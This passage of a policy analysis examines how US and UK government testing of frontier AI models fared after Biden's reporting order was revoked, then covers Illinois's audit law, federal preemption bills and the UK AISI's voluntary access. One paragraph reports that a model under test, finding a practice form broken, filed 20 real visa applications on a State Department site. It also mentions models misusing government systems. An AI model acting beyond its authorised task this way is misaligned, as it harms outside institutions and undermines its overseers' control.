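On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the order that required AI developers to report the results of safety tests to the federal government. This created a rough natural experiment by removing a possible reason for companies to allow external testing. If companies let outsiders test their models because they expect a law to require it, external testing in the United States should have fallen after the federal duty ended and a president who favoured a hands-off approach took office.

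### What the order required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order needs a basis in existing law to bind private companies. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry to support national defence. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report:

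- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company did to make the model safer.

A dual-use foundation model was, roughly, a large general-purpose model that did well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. California, New York and Illinois later used the 10^26 figure.

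The clause on red-team tests covered four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on these subjects, so a company that had done none had nothing to report.

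Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, had trained its model in 2024 using 3 × 10^26 operations. It would have had to report the results of its staff's three weeks of testing for biological weapons and cyberattack risks. It would not have had to hire outside testers, give the government access to the model, or delay the release if the results were bad. After the revocation, Larkfield could have run all the same tests without reporting the results, leaving the government with less information.

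The order gave companies some reason to expect stricter rules. Besides calling for guidance from NIST, it directed the Department of Energy to build tools and facilities for testing models for nuclear, biological and other threats. A company could reasonably have guessed that a later rule would require it to use them. The revocation removed that prospect as well as the reporting duty, and the prospect probably mattered more for external testing.

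### What companies reported

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed replacing the survey with regular reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced the plan, and the full proposal is in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

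Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned to start within six months. The department would then have sent the company questions, including about red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After its first report, a company could have stopped reporting only after confirming for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing new to declare.

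Reporting would have taken companies little effort compared with testing. The department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and thought that at most 15 companies were above its thresholds. If all 15 had reported, each would have spent an average of 333 hours a year, or about two months of one employee's time. But the law firm Hinckley Allen wrote in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for breaking the rule, and it expected a final version within months.

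Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The department does not seem to have issued a final rule before then, so in practice the reporting duty seems to have consisted of one survey and lasted just under a year.

The proposal mentions companies that had completed the survey, but the Defense Production Act keeps their answers confidential, so the public does not know what the survey found. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and it wrote that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The survey may therefore have produced more information about companies' plans and security than about red-team tests of finished models.

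### Agreements that outlived the order

The government got access to models through agreements with companies rather than through the reporting duty. In August 2024, while the order was still in force, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research, testing and evaluation, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include the other frontier companies.

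Section 4.2 did not require such agreements, so they could continue after it was revoked. But if companies had signed them mainly to prepare for a stricter federal rule, they would have had less reason to cooperate after January 2025. They might have withdrawn from the agreements, submitted fewer models or given the testers less access.

In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Commerce Department made it the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-deployment evaluations. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new administration's priorities. Developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards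 or none, and the agreements also allowed testing in classified environments.

NIST reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. This is the best single figure for US government testing, but NIST did not date the evaluations or say how many took place before release.

Without dates for the evaluations, outsiders cannot rule out that testing slowed after the revocation. Suppose the centre did exactly 40 evaluations, all after the August 2024 agreements. Just under five of the roughly 20 months that followed came before the revocation, so an even pace would put about nine evaluations in that period. The monthly rate would then have fallen only if the institute had completed ten or more by 20 January 2025, which seems like a lot for a new body with two partner companies.

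The subject of the testing also seems to have shifted from AI safety, such as making models behave in line with human values, to security threats such as cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company could take part in as many government evaluations as before but be tested for fewer kinds of danger.

### A voluntary framework for hacking tests

The White House became more interested in testing in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. According to CIO Dive, Mythos forced the administration to consider a new role for the government in evaluating AI. Trump was ready to sign an executive order on AI in late May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony, but he postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). He signed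 a nearly identical text on 2 June.

Executive Order 14409 has a narrower focus than Biden's 2023 order. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for how well a model can carry out cyberattacks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The benchmarks do not cover biological weapons, influence operations or self-replication, which the 2023 order had named alongside software flaws.

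The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access. A company can ask the government whether its model is covered and, if so, give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer because the partners get the model first, though people often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The 30-day maximum is about 21 business days, close to the 20 that the EU Code gives as an example of appropriate testing time.

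The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final figure is much closer to 14, but this doesn't show that the officials' lobbying caused the change, let alone that earlier testing had given companies influence over the order.

Suppose Larkfield gives the government its next model, and on day 25 officials find that the model can break into a power grid's control systems. They can warn Larkfield and ask it to wait, but the framework gives them no power to block the release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Larkfield could also have declined to submit the model.

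Even without the reporting duty, the government can put pressure on companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this may prefer to show officials its model early, even though the framework is voluntary.

Officials finished the framework by its August deadline. This came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). At the time, the White House had not released the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026,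 *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement in which the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends public criteria for choosing trusted partners and an assessment of the standards by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money. For now, a company can't calculate in advance whether its model will be covered, although it could under the 2023 order's computing threshold. Companies that aren't already talking to the agencies therefore find it harder to prepare for the framework.

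### Testers closer to the White House

In the autumn of 2026, CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

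By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress asked why. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

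If the critics are right, government tests may become less useful to the public as an independent check, though they could still help a company that wants officials' advice or goodwill. Because the centre no longer publishes, it is hard to tell how many evaluations it has done since May.

The government also began asking for reports again. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government and other systems, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It called this "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force did not name a statute or a penalty in its statement.

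This demand covers incidents rather than test results, but testing can cause incidents. In one case, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 visa applications. The department processed none of them.

Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then asked a Pentagon undersecretary to design a process for reporting incidents. NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices that also cover near-misses. Hoefer warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. A company worried about this might run fewer risky tests, or let fewer outsiders see them, so a reporting duty could reduce testing as well as encourage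 it.

### Why testing continued

One explanation is that the 2023 duty never had much effect on external testing. Companies did not need outsiders to comply with it, few if any finished models were above its threshold, and reporting would have taken little time. The new agreements also came at the wrong time for the opposite view. The announced agreements of August 2024 covered only Anthropic and OpenAI, at a time when reporting was compulsory and a stricter rule was weeks from being proposed. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs 15 months after the duty had ended. (Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes the three as renegotiating earlier deals, but NIST's wording could refer to the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.)

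But the duty could have helped start a practice that later continued without it. By January 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had already negotiated terms with the institute and learned how to share unreleased models with it, so continuing took less work than starting had. What happened after the revocation can show whether the practice still needed the duty, but not whether it would have begun without it.

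Another possibility is that companies expected a new federal rule to replace the old one. The 2026 agreements fit this explanation well. They came one day after reports that the White House was considering an order on testing models before release, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. Companies can't have negotiated the agreements in a day, but they may have known about the plans before the press did.

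Binding rules remained possible after Trump signed the order. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, told companies that the order might be a first step toward a broader federal framework. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord on outside auditors, called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The text they signed says that it may make sense to turn its voluntary steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

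The expectation of a new federal rule is a weaker explanation for testing in 2025. The White House favoured rapid innovation with few restrictions and showed little sign of wanting to make testing compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI could still have expected a later president or Congress to restore the reporting duty, but that was too distant and uncertain to justify much spending.

The remaining explanation is that companies benefited from giving the government access to their models. Government testers can use classified information that a private evaluator like METR may not have, and can bring in specialists from across the government. The government is also a large potential customer. Days after Executive Order 14409, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A developer that hopes to sell to those agencies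 has a good reason to let them test its models.

OpenAI's behaviour fits this explanation. By August 2026 it had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which a company that only tolerated the tests would be unlikely to do. But OpenAI might also have done so because it preferred a strong federal tester to a stricter regulator or separate rules in every state. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the May agreements and argued that the federal government should lead the evaluation of frontier models. Federal leadership would suit companies that want to avoid state rules, whatever they think of the tests.

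Companies get no formal legal benefit for taking part. The European Commission promises lighter supervision to companies that sign the Code, but Executive Order 14409 contains no such promise for participants and states that it creates no enforceable rights. The benefits must therefore be practical or political. They may include a lower risk that officials will step in after a release, as they did with Anthropic. Because that benefit depends partly on fear of government action, this explanation is hard to separate from the idea that companies expect new rules.

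The value of government access best explains why Anthropic and OpenAI continued testing through 2025, when a new federal duty seemed unlikely. Expected rules more convincingly explain why three more companies joined in May 2026, although models like Mythos also gave companies and the government more to gain from testing. Both explanations hold even if the 2023 reporting duty had little influence.

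### Other laws at the same time

The revocation removed only one of several legal reasons to test. In January 2025 the EU's duties for general-purpose models were about six months away, and California and New York enacted their own laws later that year. A company that no longer expected a federal duty could have kept testing to prepare for these laws. Some members of Congress also wanted to require pre-deployment evaluation.

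The 2023 order's four subjects for red-team testing largely match the four risks that every signatory of the European Code must consider. The order's subject of self-replication is a form of the Code's loss of control, and influencing events overlaps with harmful manipulation. Because the Code covers nearly all the tests that the order encouraged, researchers can't look for a fall in tests that only the order had encouraged. If Larkfield had cancelled its tests for biological weapons in January 2025, it would have needed them again for its next European release after August.

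The period between the revocation and the start of the EU duties on 2 August 2025 is the least affected by other laws, but few releases from it are well documented. Two cases, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, are too few to show a trend. Companies releasing models in those months could also already read drafts of the Code.

It is also unclear when companies stopped expecting a federal duty. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, so they could have started to expect its repeal months before January 2025. If they cut back on testing then, comparing the months before and after the revocation would miss part of the decline.

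All these problems are more likely to hide an effect of the 2023 order than to create a false one. European law, state laws and more capable models all gave companies reasons to test more, which could have hidden a fall in testing caused by the revocation. The US experience is therefore good evidence that government testing could continue without a federal reporting duty, but much weaker evidence that it would have continued if no other laws had been coming.

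## Preparing for state audits that federal law might override

Illinois has passed the first US state law that requires outside audits of AI developers, but the audit requirement does not begin until January 2028. Since 2025, Congress has repeatedly considered preempting, or overriding, state AI laws. A company that prepares now could therefore spend money on a requirement that Congress overrides before it applies. If companies prepare for laws because they expect to be bound by them, doubt about whether the Illinois law will survive should make them prepare less or start later.

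Research on other industries suggests that doubt does have this effect. Chang and colleagues studied proposed federal rules and found that firms reacted mainly to those likely to become final. The Illinois case differs slightly because the law has already passed, and the doubt is about whether it will last.

### What the Illinois auditor must check

The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines by the same thresholds as California. Under the text the Illinois General Assembly enacted, the duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. A company must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports might not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

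The auditor checks whether the company has complied with section 10 of the Act, which contains the main safety duties. The company must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model;
- send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks and about how it manages them.

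Among other things, the framework must explain how the company reviews test results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the enacted text limits it to section 10. The deadline for reporting serious incidents and the whistleblower protections are in other sections. An auditor therefore doesn't have to check whether a company reported an incident within the required 72 hours, but would check whether the company followed its own published incident response plan.

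The Act does not require the auditor to run the model. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, promises in its framework that staff will give each new model 50 tasks related to biological weapons and that a senior manager will review the results before release. The auditor asks for the records of the tasks and the manager's signed review. If Larkfield can produce both, it has kept its promise, even if the tasks were too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. An external evaluator would instead give the model harder tasks to see what it could do.

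The audit could still support external testing indirectly. If Larkfield promised in its framework that outsiders would test every flagship model, the auditor would have to check that they had. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. This assessment takes more judgement than checking documents off a list.

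### Who can audit, and what the public sees

The company and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other. The company can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether some common arrangements are allowed. A strict reading might, for example, rule out an auditor that accepted free use of the company's models, as METR did for its investigation at OpenAI. The Act also doesn't stop an auditor from selling the company other services, though US law often bars the firms that audit listed companies' accounts from doing so.

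Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and be competent. Competence includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Illinois does not license auditors or keep an approved list.

The company must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and describe the methods and information behind the findings. It must also name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

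Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It can remove trade secrets and details whose release would harm security. The agency and the Attorney General can ask for access to the report, but the text allows redactions in that case too, so perhaps nobody outside the company and the audit firm will read the whole report.

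Only the Attorney General can sue, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done and failing to follow the company's own framework. An auditor who finds that a company didn't follow its framework may therefore give the state evidence for a case.

One duty begins much sooner, on 1 January 2027. From then, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs of running the law. The statement covers ownership and contacts, not testing. But the state must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public will be able to see which developers accept that the law covers them.

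### When a federal audit could replace the state's

The Act allows for the possibility that Congress will pass a similar law. The state agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that a company can follow instead of the Illinois rules. To qualify, a federal rule must require serious incident reporting and independent audits that are at least as strict as those in Illinois, and must aim to deal with catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way.

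California's version of this arrangement covers only incident reporting. Illinois offers companies a larger exemption but on stricter terms, since a federal law without audits would not qualify. The White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to work with outside auditors, almost certainly doesn't qualify either, because it is voluntary.

This arrangement matters only while the Illinois law remains in force. If Congress preempted the law, it could remove the audit duty without replacing it.

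### Attempts to override state laws

The first major attempt to override state AI laws came in 2025, when Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them to a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. State legislators continued to work on AI bills. That month the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described State Senator Scott Wiener's new transparency proposals for SB 53 in California, along with the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had passed in June.

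Republicans tried again in November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress did not pass a moratorium. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. He also threatened some states' federal broadband funding. The Justice Department created the task force the following month.

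An executive order can't override a state law by itself. To strike down the Illinois Act, a court would have to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law, and Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Companies did learn from the order that the administration would fight these laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill anyway on 6 July 2026, and said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

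On 4 June, a week after the Illinois legislature finished its work, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have required private "independent verification organizations", licensed by CAISI, to audit frontier developers, with penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The trade group NetChoice objected that the audits could expose companies' trade secrets.

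A developer who read both texts that June could reasonably have expected some kind of audit, but could not have known whether a state or a federal body would set the terms. Supporters of regulation worried that the federal draft, known as the Great American AI Act, would override too many state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that overriding so many state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

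The sponsors then narrowed it. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits, transparency and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, said it would override "new state laws" on third-party auditing and a few other subjects but generally let states regulate how people use AI. Illinois had enacted its law 17 days earlier, so whether the bill would have overridden that law might have depended on what counted as "new".

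*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December, though Trahan said the two were still talking.

### The three bills before Congress in December 2026

By then Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

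| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would evaluate models | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A company needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the company | Tests come before internal use as well as release, and models must meet government safety standards |

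All three would go further than Illinois on external evaluation by having outsiders assess the models themselves. A company that had prepared only for the Illinois audit would have its records in order, but might have no secure way to give testers access to an unreleased model. The SAFE AI Act would make the biggest change. Its evaluators would be permanent government testers, whereas the Commerce Department's testing centre now evaluates models by agreement. The bill would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve.

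It is unclear how protection for "stronger" state laws would apply to Illinois, because a yearly compliance audit and a test of a model check different things and neither is simply stronger. If Congress required tests but not compliance audits, the Illinois audit would probably remain as an extra duty. If Congress required both, companies might argue that the federal audit was at least as strong as the state's and should replace it. A court might have to decide if the final bill left the question open.

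The legislative calendar also makes it harder for Congress to stop the first Illinois audits. Bills that have not passed expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors must introduce them again. Congress would then have a year to pass a preemption law before the Illinois audit duty starts in January 2028. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if the president signed it in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028, six months after the audit duty.

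But this protection for state laws could disappear in negotiations. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, and it has just one Republican backer. Trahan's earlier drafts, written with Obernolte, would have overridden state laws. If supporters need more Republican votes, preemption is an obvious concession.

### When it pays to wait

Suppose Larkfield can spend $4 million now to prepare for the Illinois audit by improving its records, rewriting its framework and running a trial audit. If it waits and the law survives, it will have to do the same work in a hurry for $10 million. If it waits and Congress overrides the law without replacing it, it will spend nothing.

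If the chance of preemption is 30%, Larkfield has a 70% chance of having to rush, so waiting costs $7 million on average. Preparing now costs $4 million, so it should prepare now. If the chance of preemption is 80%, waiting costs only $2 million on average. The two choices cost the same at 60%, because 40% of $10 million is $4 million, so Larkfield should prepare now if it thinks the chance of preemption is below 60%.

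This high threshold, which suggests that moderate doubt should not matter much, assumes that Larkfield must either start now or leave everything to the last minute. With more than a year to go, it could instead wait six months. Suppose that by then it will be clear whether Congress will override the law, and that starting at that point costs $5 million. If the chance of preemption is 40%, waiting costs an average of $3 million, because there is a 60% chance that Larkfield will have to spend the $5 million. It should therefore wait, even though 40% is well below the earlier threshold, and start now only if the chance is below 20%. In practice, the matter may still be unsettled after six months, which would make waiting less attractive, but a long lead time lets companies watch Congress before they spend.

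The risk of preparing early also depends on the kind of preemption. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Congress overrides the Illinois law, but in half of those cases it would introduce a federal audit that requires the same preparation. The chance that the work is wasted is then only 35%, and in the original choice between starting now and rushing later, Larkfield should start now. By replacing a bare moratorium with federal audits, the June draft therefore made early preparation less risky, even though it threatened the Illinois law. A company could still lose part of its investment, for instance if the auditor it had hired failed to get a federal licence.

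The case for preparing is stronger if the same work also serves the EU. Suppose preparing for Illinois would save Larkfield $3 million in Europe, where it would otherwise pay for separate records that it couldn't use in Illinois. The net cost of preparing falls to $1 million, so Larkfield should prepare rather than rush later unless it thinks the chance of preemption is above 90%.

The EU Code and California's SB 53 both already require many of the same companies to write a safety framework, assess risks and document the results. Larkfield would have to do that work whatever happened in Illinois, so doubts about the Illinois law should hardly affect whether it gets done. But neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a compliance audit. Larkfield would hire an auditor and run a trial audit mainly for Illinois, and a company unsure about preemption would be most likely to put off these steps.

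These calculations assume that Larkfield intends to obey the law. The maximum penalty for missing its first audit is $1 million, a quarter of the cost of preparing, so a company that cared only about the fine would not prepare. But anyone could see that it had published no report, and customers and investors might care about that more than the fine.

### Are companies preparing?

There is little public evidence that companies are preparing for the Illinois audit in particular, though law firms have told them to. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the law requires one, to find problems early. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else. But law firms earn money from this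 kind of work, and their advice doesn't show that any company has followed it.

Companies may be preparing despite the lack of evidence. The Act requires them to publish only the audits it makes compulsory, so a company could run a trial audit in 2027 without disclosing it. Some may also think it is too early. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 date was meant to leave roughly a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law needs.

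Companies are also hiring auditors because of an agreement with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. This adds deadlines to the September accord, but the pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

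The accord and the Illinois Act overlap considerably. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the accord's outside auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls are working, and the Illinois auditor must assess internal controls too. A company that hires an auditor by 31 December will have a full year with it before the Illinois duty begins. It could then use the same firm for both audits, provided that neither the company nor the firm has a financial interest in the other. Hiring the auditor would look like early compliance with Illinois law, whatever the company's reason for doing so.

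The Illinois law may even have helped produce the accord, which came 12 weeks after Pritzker signed the law. Companies that already have auditors can tell Congress that states don't need to require them, as some economic models of early compliance predict. They can also argue that a single national audit would be simpler than several state ones. But the accord also followed the attack on Hugging Face and other accidents with AI agents, which gave both the companies and the White House more pressing reasons to act.

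If doubt about preemption had been holding companies back, they should have started hiring auditors once preemption became less likely in late November. But the White House set its deadline within two weeks of Trahan's revised summary, so either the deadline or the lower risk of preemption could explain a burst of hiring in December. Hiring by a large developer that did not sign the accord would be better evidence. If such a developer hired a compliance auditor in 2027, while Congress still seemed unlikely to override the states, the Illinois law would be the most obvious reason.

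## Government testing in the United Kingdom without a statute

The United Kingdom has tested frontier models since 2023 through AISI, a government body, but developers are free to refuse testing. Ministers promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but by December 2026 Parliament had passed no such law. If companies accept testing because they expect a law to require it, AISI should have found it harder to get access to models as the promised law began to look less likely.

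### A bill promised and postponed

The British government tests AI models under a voluntary agreement. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers and several governments agreed to cooperate on testing new models before and after release. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the House of Commons technology committee took this to mean that developers would submit new models to AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute.

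Doubts about the agreement arose within months. Computer Weekly wrote that the committee was concerned by press reports that the institute could not get access to some models before their release. In May 2024 the committee asked the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing.

Labour won the election that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it did not list a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a bill would follow within a year. He said it would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

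Ministers reportedly delayed the bill in early 2025 to align with the new Trump administration. They reportedly delayed it again that June, by at least a year, because they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. When an MP asked in July whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark began by saying that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Under that approach, a medical regulator might check an AI tool that reads scans, but nobody would have a clear duty to test a general-purpose model before release.

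Pressure for a law continued. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as calling the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

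The government then moved toward legislation through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. The same day, the Cabinet Office said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would consider adding AI measures to the bill. Within two weeks the government had proposed a new clause. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

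The bill had still not passed on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails for AI. One is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the government will pass the cyber bill but announces no separate bill on frontier AI. In *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, Khan (2026) objected that "principles are not laws."

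### What a statute would change

AISI is a directorate of a government department, and it needs a company's consent at every stage of a test. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, plans to release a model on 1 June and AISI asks for it a month earlier. Larkfield can agree, offer the model for only the last five days of May, supply a version with all its safeguards switched on, or decline.

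A statutory right of access would rule out only the last of these. Larkfield could hand over the model on 31 May and still obey the law, so the statute would also have to set the timing. If it required 20 business days of testing, Larkfield would have to deliver a nearly finished model in early May or postpone the release.

AISI would also need a power to demand information. Testing a model doesn't necessarily reveal how the company trained it, what the company's own tests found, or whether the model has already caused an accident inside the company. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. It lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

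A statute could also make AISI more independent of ministers, who can now redirect it as they like. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. On 30 November 2026 Burnham asked it to publish a letter that afternoon about growing risks. Under a statute, AISI could decide for itself what to test and when to publish, although ministers would probably still control its budget.

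Finally, a statute could penalise a company for refusing testing, for example with a fine or a ban on selling the model in Britain. Letting AISI block a release because of what it finds would be a different power, and the committee treats the lack of a power to halt deployment as a separate gap. Parliament could therefore force Larkfield to let AISI test the model but leave the release decision to Larkfield.

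Any British law would have limited reach, because US and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a US developer might then release its model there late or not at all, particularly if the US government objected to the test.

### What AISI obtains by agreement

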